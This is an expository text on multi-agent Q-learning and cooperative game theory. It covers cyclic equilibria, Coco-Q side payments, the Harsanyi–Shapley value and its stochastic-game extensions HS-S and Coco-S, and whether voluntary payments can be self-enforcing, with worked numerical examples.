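Choosing among equilibria isn't the only difficulty. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman) constructs a game with only one equilibrium in which the players' strategies depend only on the current state, and shows that methods of this kind can't find it. The game has two states. Player 1 decides in state 1, and player 2 in state 2, whether to stay or move to the other state.

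| State | Decision | Rewards | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0, 0 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 3/4, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because she will then earn 3 in every later period. If she always sends, he prefers to send too, because each time the game comes back to him he has earned another 3. But if he always sends, she gets nothing from sending, so she keeps. If she always keeps, he has no reason to send the game back to her, so he keeps, and she prefers to send again.

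In the only equilibrium of this kind, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Zinkevich and colleagues find it surprising that the players have to randomise. In matching pennies, players randomise to stop an opponent from guessing their move. In this game, only one player moves at a time, and both always know the state and what the other has done.

In equilibrium, the action values are as follows:

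| Decision | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

Each player is indifferent between the two options, as a player must be to randomise, so the table can't be used to work out that player 1 should send with probability 2/3. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this type, there is another with the same equilibrium action values but a different equilibrium. Suppose player 2 gets 0.5 instead of 0 when player 1 keeps, and also when he sends. All eight numbers in the table stay the same, but player 1 now sends with probability 1/3.

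An algorithm that learns action values and then derives a strategy from them can't distinguish these two games. Zinkevich and colleagues suggested that also storing state values might solve this problem, but they knew of no algorithm that did so.

Value iteration doesn't converge in the original game either. If every value starts at zero, both players keep in the first round, since keeping gives a reward of 1 and sending gives 0. In the second round, player 1 switches to sending because state 2 now has a high estimated value for her. Player 2 switches to sending in the third round, player 1 switches back in the fourth, player 2 switches back in the fifth, and soon player 1 starts sending again. No selection rule can prevent this, because when only one player has a choice, the versions of Nash-Q and Correlated-Q that Zinkevich and colleagues consider all choose that player's best action.

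Zinkevich and colleagues propose accepting the cycle as the solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players cycle through a fixed sequence of strategies, one per period, and nobody gains by deviating at any point. They tested the idea on randomly generated games. When the players took turns, value iteration converged to a cycle of 100 steps or fewer 99.99% of the time. When both players acted at once, one version of Correlated-Q converged to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. By contrast, in 26% of games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight rules they tried converged to a fixed strategy.

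Cyclic equilibria therefore solve most of the convergence problem, but the players need a shared clock to know which strategy comes next. These are still equilibria of a game without payments, so neither player will give up reward to help the other unless the game's own rewards make up for the loss.

### Coco-Q

Greenwald and Littman later worked on a different approach with two co-authors. Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, assume that the players can make binding agreements and side payments. They replace the equilibrium payoffs in the update with coco values. When the players take joint action a in state x, receive rewards r₁ and r₂, and move to state x′, the update for player i is

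Qᵢ(x, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(x, a) + α [rᵢ + γ cocoᵢ(x′)].

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far each update moves the estimate, and cocoᵢ(x′) is player i's coco value in the table of current action values for x′. Every table has exactly one pair of coco values, so Coco-Q doesn't need a selection rule. At the doorway, the best total is 19 and neither player has a relative advantage, so the coco value is 9.5 each. Whoever goes first pays the other 0.5. The players still have to agree on who goes first, but their choice doesn't affect the doorway's value to either player.

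Having a single value in each state isn't enough to guarantee convergence, because errors might still grow as the calculation moves from state to state. An individual coco value can be quite sensitive to errors. In the example where the vendors' coco values are 95 and 145, suppose the estimates of both profits are 1 too high when vendor 1 is at the airport and vendor 2 is at the beach. When both are at the beach, suppose the estimate is 1 too high for vendor 1 and 1 too low for vendor 2. Half the team optimum then rises from 120 to 121, and vendor 1's relative advantage rises from −25 to −24. Her coco value goes up by 2, although no profit was off by more than 1. Multiplying by a discount factor of 0.9 still leaves an error of 1.8, which is larger than the original errors.

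Sodomka and colleagues nevertheless proved that Coco-Q converges. One can see why by tracking the sum and the difference of the two players' action values instead of the action values themselves. Write S = Q₁ + Q₂ and D = Q₁ − Q₂. The two coco values add up to the team optimum, which is the largest entry of S. The gap between them is twice player 1's relative advantage, which is the minimax value of D. Adding the two players' updates, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

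S(x, a) ← (1 − α) S(x, a) + α [r₁ + r₂ + γ max S(x′)],

D(x, a) ← (1 − α) D(x, a) + α [r₁ − r₂ + γ minimax D(x′)].

The updates for S and D don't depend on each other. The S update is ordinary Q-learning for a single decision-maker who receives both players' rewards. The D update is Minimax-Q for a zero-sum stochastic game in which player 1 tries to get as far ahead of player 2 as possible. Coco-Q therefore solves two problems with known solution methods, then recovers each player's value as half the sum plus or minus half the difference.

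Both updates shrink errors. If every entry of S is accurate to within ε, so is its largest entry. The same is true of the minimax value of D, because a player who keeps the same strategy when every entry changes by at most ε loses at most ε of what she could guarantee before. Each value then enters the previous state's estimate multiplied by γ, so a full round of value iteration reduces the largest possible error from ε to γε. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its original size. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. It can have only one fixed point, because applying it brings any two different points closer together but leaves fixed points unchanged.

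Learning from experience adds random noise and updates only one entry at a time. Littman and Szepesvári (1996) proved a general theorem that extends the convergence of such calculations to this kind of learning. The theorem covers both single-agent problems and two-player games, so it applies to both halves of Coco-Q. As usual with Q-learning, the learning rate has to fall at a suitable speed and the players have to keep trying every joint action in every state. That includes hostile actions they would never use under the agreement, because the relative advantage depends on what those actions would do.

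*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Kuhnle, Richley and Perez-Lavin, 2023) concludes that of Minimax-Q, Nash-Q, Correlated-Q and Coco-Q, only Minimax-Q and Coco-Q are both well defined and learnable, and that both are limited to two players. Coco-Q achieves this partly by assuming more: its learner must see both players' rewards, payments must be binding, and utility must be transferable. It calculates what an arbitrator would recommend, and self-interested players who learn separately won't necessarily reach the same result.

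### What Coco-Q recommends

Sodomka and colleagues used a set of examples to compare the strategies that Coco-Q learns with those that earlier multiagent Q-learning algorithms learn. Zinkevich and colleagues' game also suits this comparison because it is small enough to solve by hand.

The pair does best if player 1 sends once and player 2 then keeps forever. From state 2, this gives them a total of 4 in every period, worth 4/(1 − 3/4) = 16. From state 1, the plan is worth 3 + 3/4 × 16 = 15.

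In the contest over who gets further ahead, player 1 keeps, because sending would put her 3 behind immediately. From state 1, she can therefore guarantee a lead of 1 in every period, worth 4. In state 2, player 2 would fall 2 further behind each period by keeping, so he sends the game back, and her lead is worth 3/4 × 4 = 3. The coco values are

- in state 1, (15 + 4)/2 = 9.5 for player 1 and (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5 for player 2, and
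- in state 2, (16 + 3)/2 = 9.5 for player 1 and (16 − 3)/2 = 6.5 for player 2.

Two other algorithms help to put these numbers in context. Under Littman's Friend-Q, each player assumes that the other will act in the way that is best for that player. Under Foe-Q, each assumes that the other will do the most harm. Starting from state 1, the payoffs are as follows, with payments included for Coco-Q:

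| Rule | Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | Sends | Sends | 0, 6.9 |
| Foe-Q | Keeps | Keeps | 4, 0 |
| Equilibrium | Sends with probability 2/3 | Sends with probability 5/12 | 4, 5.3 |
| Coco-Q | Sends | Keeps | 9.5, 5.5 |

Friend-Q leads player 1 to rely on a favour that player 2 doesn't return, and Foe-Q leads both players to give up on cooperation. Zinkevich and colleagues point out that neither pair of choices is an equilibrium. Coco-Q's choices aren't an equilibrium without payments either, because player 2 would rather send the game back and collect another 3. With the payments, both players do better than in the equilibrium, and neither has to randomise. Player 1 gets most of the gain, since player 2 gets only slightly more than his equilibrium payoff of about 5.3.

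### Working out the payment in each state

The coco values determine how much each player should get from a state onwards, but the players also need to know how much to pay and when. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026), in an expanded version of Kuhnle and colleagues' paper under the same title, give a rule for this. In each state, the players take the joint action a* with the highest total value. The payment to player i is then her coco value minus what that action earns her:

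sᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − [rᵢ(x, a*) + γ Σ P(x, a*, x′) Vᵢ(x′)].

Player i receives the payment if the result is positive and makes it if the result is negative. The payments in each state sum to zero because the coco values and the earnings from a* both sum to the team optimum.

In Zinkevich and colleagues' game, player 1's coco value is 9.5 in both states. Sending earns her nothing immediately and 3/4 × 9.5 = 7.125 from state 2 onwards, so player 2 pays her the remaining 2.375 when she sends. In state 2, she earns 3 + 7.125 = 10.125 when player 2 keeps, so she pays him the extra 0.625 in every period that he keeps. Each payment compensates the player who receives it for making a choice that hurts their own position in the contest.

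This holds in general. Write W(x) for the lead that player 1 can guarantee from state x onwards. Half of the total cancels out of the payment rule, which leaves

s₁(x) = ½ [W(x) − (r₁ − r₂) − γW(x′)]

if the next state x′ is certain. The expression in brackets is the amount by which the agreed action reduces her lead, compared with what she could have guaranteed. She receives half of it. If the agreed action is also her best move in the contest, and player 2 is making his best move too, nobody pays anything in that period.

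### When the payment falls due

The timing of the payments depends on what the players could still do to each other. For example, a game might have two states and a discount factor of 0.9. In state 1, both players earn 0. Only player 1 can move the game to state 2, where it stays from the next period onwards. In state 2, player 1 earns −1 and player 2 earns 3 in every period. Without a payment, player 1 never moves the game to state 2, and both players earn 0.

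Suppose the move is irreversible. In state 2, nobody has any choices left, so the values are what the players will earn there: −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 for player 1 and 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 for player 2, a total of 20. From state 1, moving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the pair. In the contest, player 1 would stay in state 1, where neither player gets ahead, so they split the 18 equally and the coco value is 9 each. Moving earns her 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9 before any payment, so player 2 pays her 9 − (−9) = 18 when she moves and nothing after that.

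Now suppose player 1 can return to state 1 at the start of any period, in time to avoid that period's loss. The best totals are still 18 from state 1 and 20 from state 2. But she can now return from state 2 to stop player 2 from getting ahead, so each player's coco value there is 10. Moving to state 2 earns her 0.9 × 10 = 9, which equals her coco value in state 1, so player 2 pays her nothing when she moves. Staying in state 2 for another period earns her −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is 2 less than her coco value there, so player 2 pays her 2 in every period that she stays.

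| | Irreversible move | Player 1 can return |
|---|---|---|
| Coco values in state 1 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| Coco values in state 2 | −10, 30 | 10, 10 |
| Payment when player 1 moves | 18 | 0 |
| Payment in each period in state 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two schedules are worth the same. A payment of 2 in every period, starting one period after the move, has a discounted value of 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

The payments come at different times because player 1 gives up her threat at different times. Her threat is to withhold the 3 that player 2 earns in state 2. If she can't return, she loses this threat for good when she moves, so he has to pay for the whole future then. If she can return, she still has the threat at the start of every period and gives it up for only one period at a time, so he pays each period.

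There are cases in between. Suppose that each time player 1 moves to state 2 or renews her stay, she commits herself to k periods there, starting with the next one. Player 2 then pays her 18 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) each time she commits:

| Length of commitment | Payment per commitment |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.8 |
| 5 periods | 7.4 |
| 10 periods | 11.7 |
| Forever | 18 |

With one-period commitments, the payment is 1.8 instead of 2 because he pays one period in advance. The coco value in state 1 is 9 for each player in all four cases.

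The outcome of an action may also be uncertain. Suppose the move is irreversible but succeeds only half the time, and player 1 can try again in the next period if it fails. The value of state 1 falls to about 8.2 for each player, and the payment rule gives 9 per attempt. Player 2 could pay 9 each time player 1 tries, or 18 only when player 1 succeeds, which has the same average. Chen and colleagues also describe payments that would bring each player exactly to their coco value after every outcome, not just on average, but these payments add up to zero only on average. In this example, player 1 would receive about 17.2 after a success, while player 2 would pay about 18.8. After a failure, both players would have to receive about 0.8, so the money would have to come from someone else.

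### One agreement or many

So far, the players have recalculated their values in every state, as if negotiating a new agreement each time. They could instead negotiate once, at the start, with threats that cover the whole future. Kohlberg and Neyman define the solution of a stochastic game this way. With two players and transferable utility, their solution amounts to applying the coco formula once, to the players' rewards over the whole game.

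Chen and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same values in two-player games, but the approaches can differ with more players. The proof uses the same split into a sum and a difference. Recalculating the difference state by state is how Shapley solved zero-sum stochastic games, so it gives the same answer as a threat planned for the whole future.

Kohlberg and Neyman's solution also exists when players don't discount future rewards and care only about their long-run average reward. In the two-state example, that average would be 1 per period for each player. But no theorem guarantees that every undiscounted stochastic game has even an approximate Nash equilibrium, whatever the number of players. Kohlberg and Neyman avoid this problem because their solution relies only on minimax values in games between two sides.

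Players who can make binding promises don't have to pay on Coco-Q's schedule. After an irreversible move, player 2 could pay 2 per period instead of 18 at once, which might suit him better, since he earns only 3 per period. But he would then be in debt to player 1. Under Coco-Q's schedule, each player's expected return from then on, including payments, always equals their coco value in the current state, so neither ever owes the other for past moves. With instalments, player 2 would keep receiving 3 per period even if he stopped paying, so player 1 would depend entirely on outside enforcement. If the move were reversible, she could respond to a missed payment by leaving state 2, though that may not be enough to keep him paying.

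## What changes with three or more players?

The coco value depends on a contest in which each of two players tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. With three players, no single contest can replace it. If each player still tried to get ahead of the others, the contest would have three sides, and the minimax theorem covers only two. Players could also team up, so a player's strength may depend on who joins her.

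Kalai and Kalai restricted their theory to two players. In larger games, their five axioms together conflict with a mild condition about dummy players, who take no active part. Rachmilevitch studies this condition in *On the difficulty of extending the coco value*.

This kind of conflict can arise in the Sacrifice game if we add an onlooker who has no choices and always gets 0.1. It seems reasonable for the onlooker to keep the 0.1 and for the other two players to get 1 each, as they would without the onlooker. But before any payment, the player who can make the sacrifice gets 0 or −1, always less than the onlooker. Payoff dominance therefore requires the onlooker's value to be at least as large as hers, which rules out giving the onlooker 0.1 and her 1.

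Payoff dominance is plausible for two players because any payment one receives comes from the other. With three or more players, one player can pay another while a third looks on, so the payment doesn't indicate how strong the recipient is compared with the onlooker.

### The Harsanyi–Shapley value

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution for larger groups in 1963, combining Nash's idea of threats with Shapley's formula for dividing a total. His procedure was complicated, but Kohlberg and Neyman found a simpler formula for the same value and a set of axioms that justifies it.

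Their approach replaces the single contest with many contests that each have two sides. Take any coalition S, meaning any group of players, and suppose that its members act as one player against everyone else, who also act as one player. The coalition's threat power is the largest lead it can guarantee:

δ(S) = max over x of min over y of [total payoff of S − total payoff of everyone else],

where x is a joint strategy for the coalition and y is a joint strategy for the others. Both can be mixed. Since there are only two sides, the minimax theorem applies, and the threat power of the others is −δ(S). The coalition of all the players has no opponents, so its threat power is the team optimum.

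A player's Harsanyi–Shapley value is an average of the threat powers of the coalitions she belongs to. Write δᵢ,ₖ for the average threat power of the coalitions of size k that include player i. With n players,

HSᵢ = (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ)/n.

For player 1 in a three-player game, this is

HS₁ = ⅓ [δ(1) + ½(δ(1,2) + δ(1,3)) + δ(1,2,3)].

With two players, player 1's value equals her coco value, ½[δ(1) + δ(1,2)], which is half the lead over player 2 that she can guarantee plus half the team optimum. If the players are imagined entering a room in random order, each player's value is the average threat power of the group in the room just after that player enters.

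Suppose player 1 can accept a loss of 1 so that players 2 and 3 gain 2 each. If she declines, everyone gets 0. The threat powers are as follows:

| Coalition | Lead if player 1 declines | Lead if player 1 accepts | Threat power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | −1 − 4 = −5 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 0 | −1 + 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 + 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 | 3 |

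The remaining coalitions are the opponents of those in the first three rows, so their threat powers are also 0. Each player's value is 3/3 = 1. Player 1 accepts the loss, and players 2 and 3 each pay her 1, which leaves each player with 1.

This division assumes that all three players join the agreement. As in the earlier public-good example, player 3 would do better by staying out if the other two still made a deal.

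A player with no choices may still have to pay the others. Kohlberg and Neyman add a third player to the earlier game in which two players choose A or B and get at most 2 each. The third player has no choices and always gets the same payoff as the other two. The best total is now 6, but the values are 2 2/9 for each active player and 1 5/9 for the third. The active players could hurt the third player by failing to coordinate, so the third player pays each of them 2/9. An axiom that lets the others ignore an inactive player is therefore safe only if the inactive player's payoff doesn't depend on the others' choices.

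### Axioms for any number of players

Kohlberg and Neyman proved that the Harsanyi–Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

1. Efficiency: the players' values add up to the team optimum.
2. Symmetry: two players with identical payoffs and interchangeable actions have the same value.
3. Null player: a player who always gets 0 and can't affect anyone's payoff has a value of 0.
4. Additivity: if the same players play two unrelated games at once, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games.
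5. Balanced threats: if every coalition has a threat power of 0, every player has a value of 0.

The proof first shows that a game's threat powers determine each player's value. For any game, Kohlberg and Neyman construct a counterpart with the opposite threat powers. If the players play both games at once, the threat powers cancel, so by balanced threats each player's value in the combined game is 0. By additivity, each player's value in the original game is then the negative of their value in the counterpart. Two games with the same threat powers can share a counterpart, so they have the same values.

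The last step is to find the values for each possible set of threat powers. Kohlberg and Neyman build these sets from simple games in which each member of some group gets 1 if all the members consent, and everyone gets 0 otherwise. People outside the group are null players and the members are interchangeable, so each member's value must be 1. Additivity and similar games with the opposite threat powers then give the values in every other case.

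The same theorem shows that each player's value is at least what that player could guarantee alone. The theorem also extends to games with private information, in which the members of a coalition pool what they know.

An older method, which combines work by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with Shapley's formula, starts instead from the total that each coalition can guarantee for itself. Like the two-player method based on guarantees, it doesn't account for how much a threat hurts the player who makes it. Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate the difference with two firms that want to stop competing and share a monopoly profit. Either firm could flood the market and wipe out the other's profit, so the older method divides the money equally even if one firm has much lower costs. But flooding the market costs the inefficient firm more, so the Harsanyi–Shapley value gives that firm less.

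Suppose three firms in the model would earn 12, 8 and 6 as monopolists. The team optimum is 12, which they reach when the most efficient firm produces everything. All three firms share the first 6 equally, the two most efficient firms share the next 2 equally, and the most efficient firm keeps the last 4. They end up with 7, 3 and 2.

### Playing opponents off against each other

Suppose player 1 can approve a project that gives every player 1, or block it so that everyone gets 0. With one other player, blocking puts neither player ahead of the other, and each player's value is 1. With two other players, player 1's value is 4/3 and each other player's value is 5/6, so they each pay her 1/6 to approve the project, even though she also benefits from it.

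Player 1 gains because either of the others would be a useful ally. She and player 2 can approve the project and finish 1 ahead of player 3, and she and player 3 could do the same against player 2. Players 2 and 3 can't get ahead of her, because she would block the project.

This advantage can outweigh lower payoffs. If player 1 gets 0.9 from approving and −0.6 from blocking, she gets less than either of the others whatever she does. Yet her value is about 1.07, while each of theirs is about 0.92. Kohlberg and Neyman conclude that the payoff dominance axiom must be dropped when there are more than two players. Their value still satisfies the other four coco axioms.

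They use the same kind of game to measure how much a corrupt official could extract in bribes. With a very large number of businesses that each need approval for a project worth 1, and officials who must approve all the projects or none, the officials' combined share of the total approaches:

| Who has to approve | Officials' share |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Both of two officials | 42% |
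| Either of two officials | 8% |

A second official whose approval is also needed adds another threat, while one who could approve the projects alone makes the first official's refusal much less of a threat. Penalties for blocking projects also reduce an official's share. If blocking cost a single official half as much as it cost all the businesses together, that share would fall from a quarter to a sixteenth.

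### Two ways to include the future

The two-player results for stochastic games relied on tracking the sum and the difference of the players' values. With three or more players, each pair has its own difference to track. In the 2026 version of Kuhnle and colleagues' paper, Chen and co-authors propose two extensions of the Harsanyi–Shapley value to deal with this problem.

HS-S measures each coalition's threat power over the whole future. From every state, the coalition plays a zero-sum stochastic game against everyone else, and the Harsanyi–Shapley formula averages the results. Coco-S works like Coco-Q, but uses the Harsanyi–Shapley value of each state's payoff table instead of the coco value.

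The two methods agree for two players but can differ for three. Chen and colleagues give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, everyone earns 0, and only player 1 has a choice: stay there or move the game permanently to state 2. In state 2, the players earn 1, −2 and 1 in every period. The values are:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2, both methods | 2 | −4 | 2 |
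| State 1, HS-S | 4/3 | −5/3 | 1/3 |
| State 1, Coco-S | 5/4 | −7/4 | 1/2 |

The total is 0 in both states, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the values reflect only their threats. The methods differ in how they evaluate what players 1 and 2 could do to player 3. If threats are computed over the whole future, players 1 and 2 could stay in state 1 forever, so player 3 would never get ahead of them. HS-S therefore gives player 3, acting alone, a threat power of 0.

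Under Coco-S, players 1 and 2 can threaten to stay for only one period. After that, everyone receives their Coco-S value for state 1. Player 3's value there is 1/2 and the other two values add up to −1/2, which gives player 3 a lead of 1, or 0.5 after discounting. Player 3's threat power is therefore 0.5 instead of 0, which in turn supports the higher value.

Chen and colleagues suggest a range of methods in between, in which coalitions plan their threats for k periods. In this example, player 3's value is 1/2 for k = 1, 2/5 for k = 2 and 4/11 for k = 3, and it approaches the HS-S value of 1/3 as k grows.

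Coco-S loses information because it carries only one number per player from each state to the next. With two players, the two values are enough to recover the team optimum and player 1's lead. With three players, there are three values but four independent threat powers, one for each player alone and one for the whole group. With 12 players, there are 12 values and 2,048 independent threat powers. In state 1 of the example, calculating player 3's lead from the HS-S values alone gives 1/3 − (4/3 − 5/3) = 2/3, but the correct threat power is 0.

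### The axiom that each method breaks

Chen and colleagues extended Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms to stochastic games and proved that HS-S is the only value that satisfies them all. Coco-S satisfies efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom, but with three or more players it can violate balanced threats. In their version of this axiom, everyone must get the same value if every coalition other than the whole group has a threat power of 0. They call it "weak" balanced threats, but it is more demanding than Kohlberg and Neyman's published axiom because it also applies when the whole group has something to gain.

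They demonstrate the violation with a three-player game in which no coalition smaller than the whole group has any threat power. HS-S gives each player about 13.57 in the starting state. Coco-S gives 13.92, 13.37 and 13.42, with the most going to the player whose actions most affect whether the game moves to a less valuable state. When all three players have equal values, a lone player trails the other two combined by one player's share because it is outnumbered. That gap is smaller in the less valuable state, so Coco-S counts the ability to move the game there as strength, even though it doesn't help anyone get ahead.

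HS-S breaks a different axiom, Markov consistency, which requires the value in each state to equal the Harsanyi–Shapley value of that state's payoff table, with the same values used as continuation values. Coco-S is defined this way. When the axiom holds, each payment can be explained using only the current state and the values of the possible next states. Under HS-S, a payment may also reflect threats that a coalition could make much later.

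HS-S always gives exactly one set of values, because each coalition's zero-sum game has only one value in each state. Chen and colleagues proved that Coco-S has at least one solution for every finite game with a discount factor below 1, and that the solution is unique for all two-player games and for three-player games with two states.

For larger games, uniqueness depends on a condition that limits how far repeated updates can magnify differences between states. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every finite game meets this condition. They checked more than 2,500 random games with three or four players and up to eight states, and the relevant measure never exceeded 0.94, below the limit of 1. But they also constructed sets of transition probabilities, not derived from any game, for which the measure reaches about 1.14. A proof of the conjecture would therefore have to use a property specific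 to games.

Value iteration may not find the solution even if it is unique, because a round of Coco-S updates may not shrink the largest error. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, value iteration converged from several starting points in every game.

Chen and colleagues say Coco-S payments make cooperation individually rational in every state, meaning each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. But in discussing their experiments, they say they haven't established this guarantee for Coco-S. It seems to follow from Kohlberg and Neyman's theorem if the discount factor is below 1. In each state's table, a player's value is at least what they could guarantee there, given the continuation values. Repeating the argument for those continuation values, one period further ahead each time, extends the guarantee to the whole game.

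Even then, the guarantee is modest. In the earlier project example, players 2 and 3 have a value of 5/6, which is more than the 0 they can guarantee themselves but less than the 1 they would get if player 1 followed her own interest.

### Results on small grids

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in six small games, including four on grids. In the grid games, players lose 1 point for each attempted move and 0.1 for staying put. The game ends as soon as anyone reaches a goal, so players can all collect their rewards only if they arrive at the same time. A goal is worth 100 points unless stated otherwise.

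In the Coordination game, players A, B and C each have their own goal, and B starts closest to hers. She could end the game before the others arrive, so they pay her to wait. In Friend-or-Foe, players A, B and C each have a goal worth 1,000 three steps away and start one step from a shared goal worth 100. Player D starts two steps from the shared goal and has no other goal. The others could take the shared goal immediately, so D pays them to leave it alone. Once they have moved away, D could end the game by taking it, so they pay D to wait.

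| Game | Player | HS-S value | HS-S net payment received | Coco-S value | Coco-S net payment received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A and C, each | 62.0 | −32.0 | 49.8 | −44.2 |
| Coordination | B | 161.6 | 64.0 | 185.9 | 88.3 |
| Friend-or-Foe | A, B and C, each | 780.6 | −216.4 | 901.0 | −96.0 |
| Friend-or-Foe | D | 747.2 | 649.3 | 385.8 | 287.9 |

In both games, the two methods recommend the same route and differ only in how they divide the total. For example, Player D's position in Friend-or-Foe is worth almost twice as much under HS-S as under Coco-S. Almost all of the difference comes from the first step, where D pays the others a total of 349 under HS-S and 710.5 under Coco-S. D then receives 998.4 under both methods. The players would therefore have to agree on a method before they could agree on a payment.

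Chen and colleagues find the Coco-S payments more intuitive. In the Coordination game, for example, A and C each pay B 7.6 when she first waits, while HS-S gives her almost nothing until the third step. If the promises are binding, though, the timing doesn't affect how much she ends up with.

The methods agree completely in the Prisoners game, where four players can head for their own goals or compete for a shared one in the middle. The utilitarian version of Correlated-Q sends everyone to the shared goal, which each player has a one-in-four chance of reaching, for an average of 24. With side payments, all four players reach their own goals.

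Correlated-Q converged in only one other game, a repeated two-player game of Chicken. It did not converge in the Coordination game, Friend-or-Foe, a grid game with obstacles that block half of all attempts to cross them, or an escape-room game. In the escape room, two players have to hold a lever, losing 1 each, while a third leaves through the door and earns 10. HS-S and Coco-S both give each player 8/3, so the player who leaves pays each of the others about 3.67.

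These results show that both methods can produce usable payments in small games with known rules. They don't test the theorems directly, because the grid games and the escape room used a discount factor of 1 and the theorems require one below 1.

### Too many coalitions

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra player, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues estimate the values by sampling. They pick a coalition size at random, then a random coalition of that size, calculate its threat power, and average over many draws. The number of draws they need for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of players.

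They tested this on a 12-player game with two states. Everyone earns 0 in the starting state. In the other state, which is permanent, eight players earn 1 and four lose 2 in every period. Three of the eight who would gain have to agree unanimously to move there. The results, averaged over ten runs with 3,000 sampled coalitions, were:

| Method | Exact calculation | Sampling | Largest error in any value |
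|---|---|---|---|
| HS-S | 160 seconds | 101 seconds | 0.33 |
| Coco-S | 386 seconds | 240 seconds | 0.13 |

Sampling cut the computing time by less than 40%, because 3,000 draws is not far below the 4,096 coalitions in the full calculation. A more efficient exact method would solve one contest for each pairing of a coalition with its opponents, or 2,048 in all. Sampling could save much more time with more players. Thirty players can form over a billion coalitions but would need only about six or seven times as many draws as 12 players. Each draw still requires solving a contest between two groups, and the number of joint actions available to a group grows exponentially with its size.

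## Can a promise of payment hold when nobody enforces it?

All the payments calculated so far assume that someone enforces them. Without enforcement, a player pays only if the others can make refusing worse for that player than paying. In the earlier two-state game, player 1 loses 1 and player 2 gains 3 in every period they spend in state 2. If player 1 is free to leave, player 2 pays her 2 per period under the coco value.

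Suppose he misses a payment and she responds by returning to state 1 for good. He saves 2 now. But he was keeping 3 − 2 = 1 per period, and he loses that from the next period onwards. He therefore prefers to pay if

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 2,

which means that the discount factor γ must be at least 2/3. At γ = 0.9, missing a payment saves him 2 and costs him 9. At γ = 0.5, it costs him only 1, so he would keep the money. Player 1 can foresee this, so she would never move to state 2. Her threat is credible because staying without payment costs her 1 per period.

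A smaller payment is easier to sustain. If he pays p per period, missing a payment saves him p and costs him 3 − p in every later period, so he pays as long as p ≤ 3γ. She needs at least 1 to cover her loss. Some payment is therefore self-enforcing whenever γ is at least 1/3.

The players can keep the coco division at these lower discount factors by changing the payment schedule. At γ = 0.5, the coco value in state 1 is 1 each. He can pay her 1 before she moves, then 1 in every period that she stays. The later payments only cover her losses, so she ends up with the initial 1. Net of these later payments, he gains 2 per period from the next period onwards. This has a discounted value of 2, so he also ends up with 1 after subtracting the initial payment.

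The order of moves within a period also matters. If he pays the 2 before she decides whether to stay, she is the one who could cheat, by taking the money and leaving. She would gain 1 now and lose 1 in every later period, so she stays if γ is at least 1/2. Paying in advance works at a lower discount factor because she has less to gain from cheating than he does.

### Moves that can't be undone

Player 1 can't undo her move to state 2, so she loses her threat once she makes it, and a promise to pay her afterwards is worthless however patient player 2 is. He would have to pay first, but then she could keep the money and stay in state 1, since moving leaves her 9 worse off at γ = 0.9. Neither order works unless a third party holds the money until she moves.

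Dividing the move into smaller steps can help. Suppose, as before, that player 1 commits herself to k periods at a time and player 2 pays her each time she commits. If he doesn't pay, she has to finish those k periods, but she won't renew. He then pays the coco amount only if γᵏ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.9, that allows commitments of up to three periods:

| Length of commitment | Payment | Future gain he loses by not paying | Does he pay? |
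|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.8 | 8.1 | Yes |
| 3 periods | 4.9 | 6.6 | Yes |
| 4 periods | 6.2 | 5.9 | No |
| 10 periods | 11.7 | 3.1 | No |
| Forever | 18 | 0 | No |

Uncertainty can also help a promise hold, as in the earlier case where an irreversible move succeeds only half the time. Player 2 will never pay after a success, but he will pay after a failure because he wants her to try again. At γ = 0.9, a payment of 10 after each failure makes her willing to try, since she loses 10 after a success, which is equally likely. His prospects after a failure are worth about 16.4, so he pays. If an attempt were more than about 63% likely to succeed, he would pay too rarely to make trying worthwhile for her.

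Goldlücke and Kranz (2016), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, find the same pattern in an employment example. A worker can make a durable product for an employer, who gets 1 per period once it exists. Effort e, between 0 and 1, costs the worker ce and is also the probability of success. If the employer can see the effort, it is sustainable only if

(1 − γ)c ≤ γ²(1 − e).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the employer can induce the worker to put in at most about 88% of full effort. Full effort is impossible at any γ below 1, because full effort would make the product certain to exist in the next period, and the employer would have no reason to pay.

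### Voluntary payments in any stochastic game

Goldlücke and Kranz's general model covers any number of players and states. Each period has two stages. In the first, players may give money to each other or effectively burn it by giving it to an outsider. These payments are voluntary, and everyone sees them. In the second, players choose their actions, receive their rewards and move to the next state.

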